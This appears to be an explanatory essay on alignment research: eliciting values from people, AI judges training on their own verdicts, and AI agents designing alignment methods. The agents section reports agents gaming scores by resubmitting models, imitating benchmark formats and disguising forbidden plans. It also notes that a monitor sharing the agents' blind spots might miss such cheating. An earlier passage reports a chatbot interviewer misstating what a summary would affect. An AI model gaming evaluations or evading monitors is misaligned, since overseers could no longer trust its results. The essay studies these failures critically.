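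That figure measures whether people accepted the result, not how often they agreed about a pair of values or whether they were right. The network is coherent partly because the researchers recorded a link only where most voters agreed. A larger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by also writing each story in reverse, so that the person moves from curiosity to discipline, and counting how often people call both changes wise.

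One published interview shows how a summary can omit an important restriction. The participant wanted ChatGPT to help Christians follow their faith, but objected to its encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow theirs. The chatbot conducting the interview wrote a summary that covered users of any religion. When the participant protested, it replied that the summary would affect only the participant's own conversations, although the study's aim was to find values for a model that everyone would use. The participant accepted the summary "but only with fellow Christians", a restriction that doesn't appear in it.

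In the study, the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, it rose to the top when the ranking also counted indirect support, which gave more weight to wins over highly rated values. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This suggests that a large group can recognise the value of relevant experience, but it is only one example, and the result depends on how the votes are combined.

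### AI models that judge the judges

People can't review every verdict an AI judge gives in training, so some researchers have handed level 2 to AI models as well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024), a small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each answer 11 times on a five-point scale. For the answer whose scores varied most, it then compared pairs of its own judgements and chose the one it rated more accurate. The researchers trained the model on the results to improve both its answers and its judgements.

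After four rounds, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in 39.4% of comparisons, up from 22.9% at the start. Another AI model judged the comparisons, and the results were corrected for answer length. A version without the level-2 step reached 35.5%. The model first learned to judge from a five-point rubric and some rankings of answers, both supplied by people, but nobody corrected its level-2 verdicts.

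Those verdicts soon became almost worthless because the model was doing little more than picking the judgement with the higher score. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score it gave also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Wu and colleagues trained the model's judging in only the first two rounds. They found the bias with a simple count, but such a count only finds biases that somebody thinks to look for.

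Later systems use more outside checks. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, for example, learned from grades that mathematicians gave. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a test called RubricEval that checks an AI judge's answer to each rubric item, so that errors on separate items can't cancel out in the total. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. Its method uses several judges and includes their disagreement in the training signal. Disagreement can expose a doubtful verdict, but not a mistake that all the judges share.

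### Agents that improve alignment methods

AI agents can also take over the design of training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and used the scores to plan the next attempt. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

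The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each fault and people couldn't revise their ideas. But human ideas didn't help as starting points either, since 30 runs that began from one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

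People still decided what counted as success. They chose the faults and the benchmarks, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 40%. This matters because methods that the agents had tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise.

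People also set rules, such as a ban on training with benchmark data. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a method that the researchers reported. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed cheating because of a blind spot it shares with the agents.

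The hidden benchmark would expose a method that had only fitted the visible ones. The researchers also ran automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeated the training on larger models. None of these checks would reveal a fault that nobody had thought to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is hard to supervise in this way. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, its results could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. They did not measure this, but their argument applies Shah's worry to the choice of benchmarks, where people still have the most influence.

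### Moving between rules and cases

If people discover their criteria by grading, they should test a rule on cases before they train on it, and expect to change it. When the rule and their own verdict disagree, they have to decide which one is wrong. OpenAI already tests its rubrics this way, by checking them against human labels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, because no set of principles can anticipate every case. The Model Spec illustrates its principle "assume best intentions" with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that starts by demanding an ethical justification breaks the rule, which a reader might not have guessed from the wording alone.

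Shankar and colleagues found some evidence for combining the two when they compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on AI-written product descriptions. EvalGen had criteria that people had confirmed and 16 graded examples, while the automatic tool generated its own criteria and had grades for all 100 descriptions. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, and the automatic tool caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, the two tools did equally well. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which may have favoured EvalGen.

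A system could apply the tenant's advice to a letter, a recipe and a tenancy agreement, so that the tenant could limit the advice to letters before it affected any training. The system should then test the revised advice on the earlier cases, in case the change made any of the results worse.

People can also fit a rule too closely to the cases in front of them, so a developer should hold some cases back, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark. The order of the cases should vary from person to person, and someone other than the rule's author should choose at least some of them, because the author has probably already considered the ones that come easily to mind. OpenAI makes many of its revisions in response to public complaints and unexpected behaviour, so it finds some gaps in its rules only after people have started using the model.
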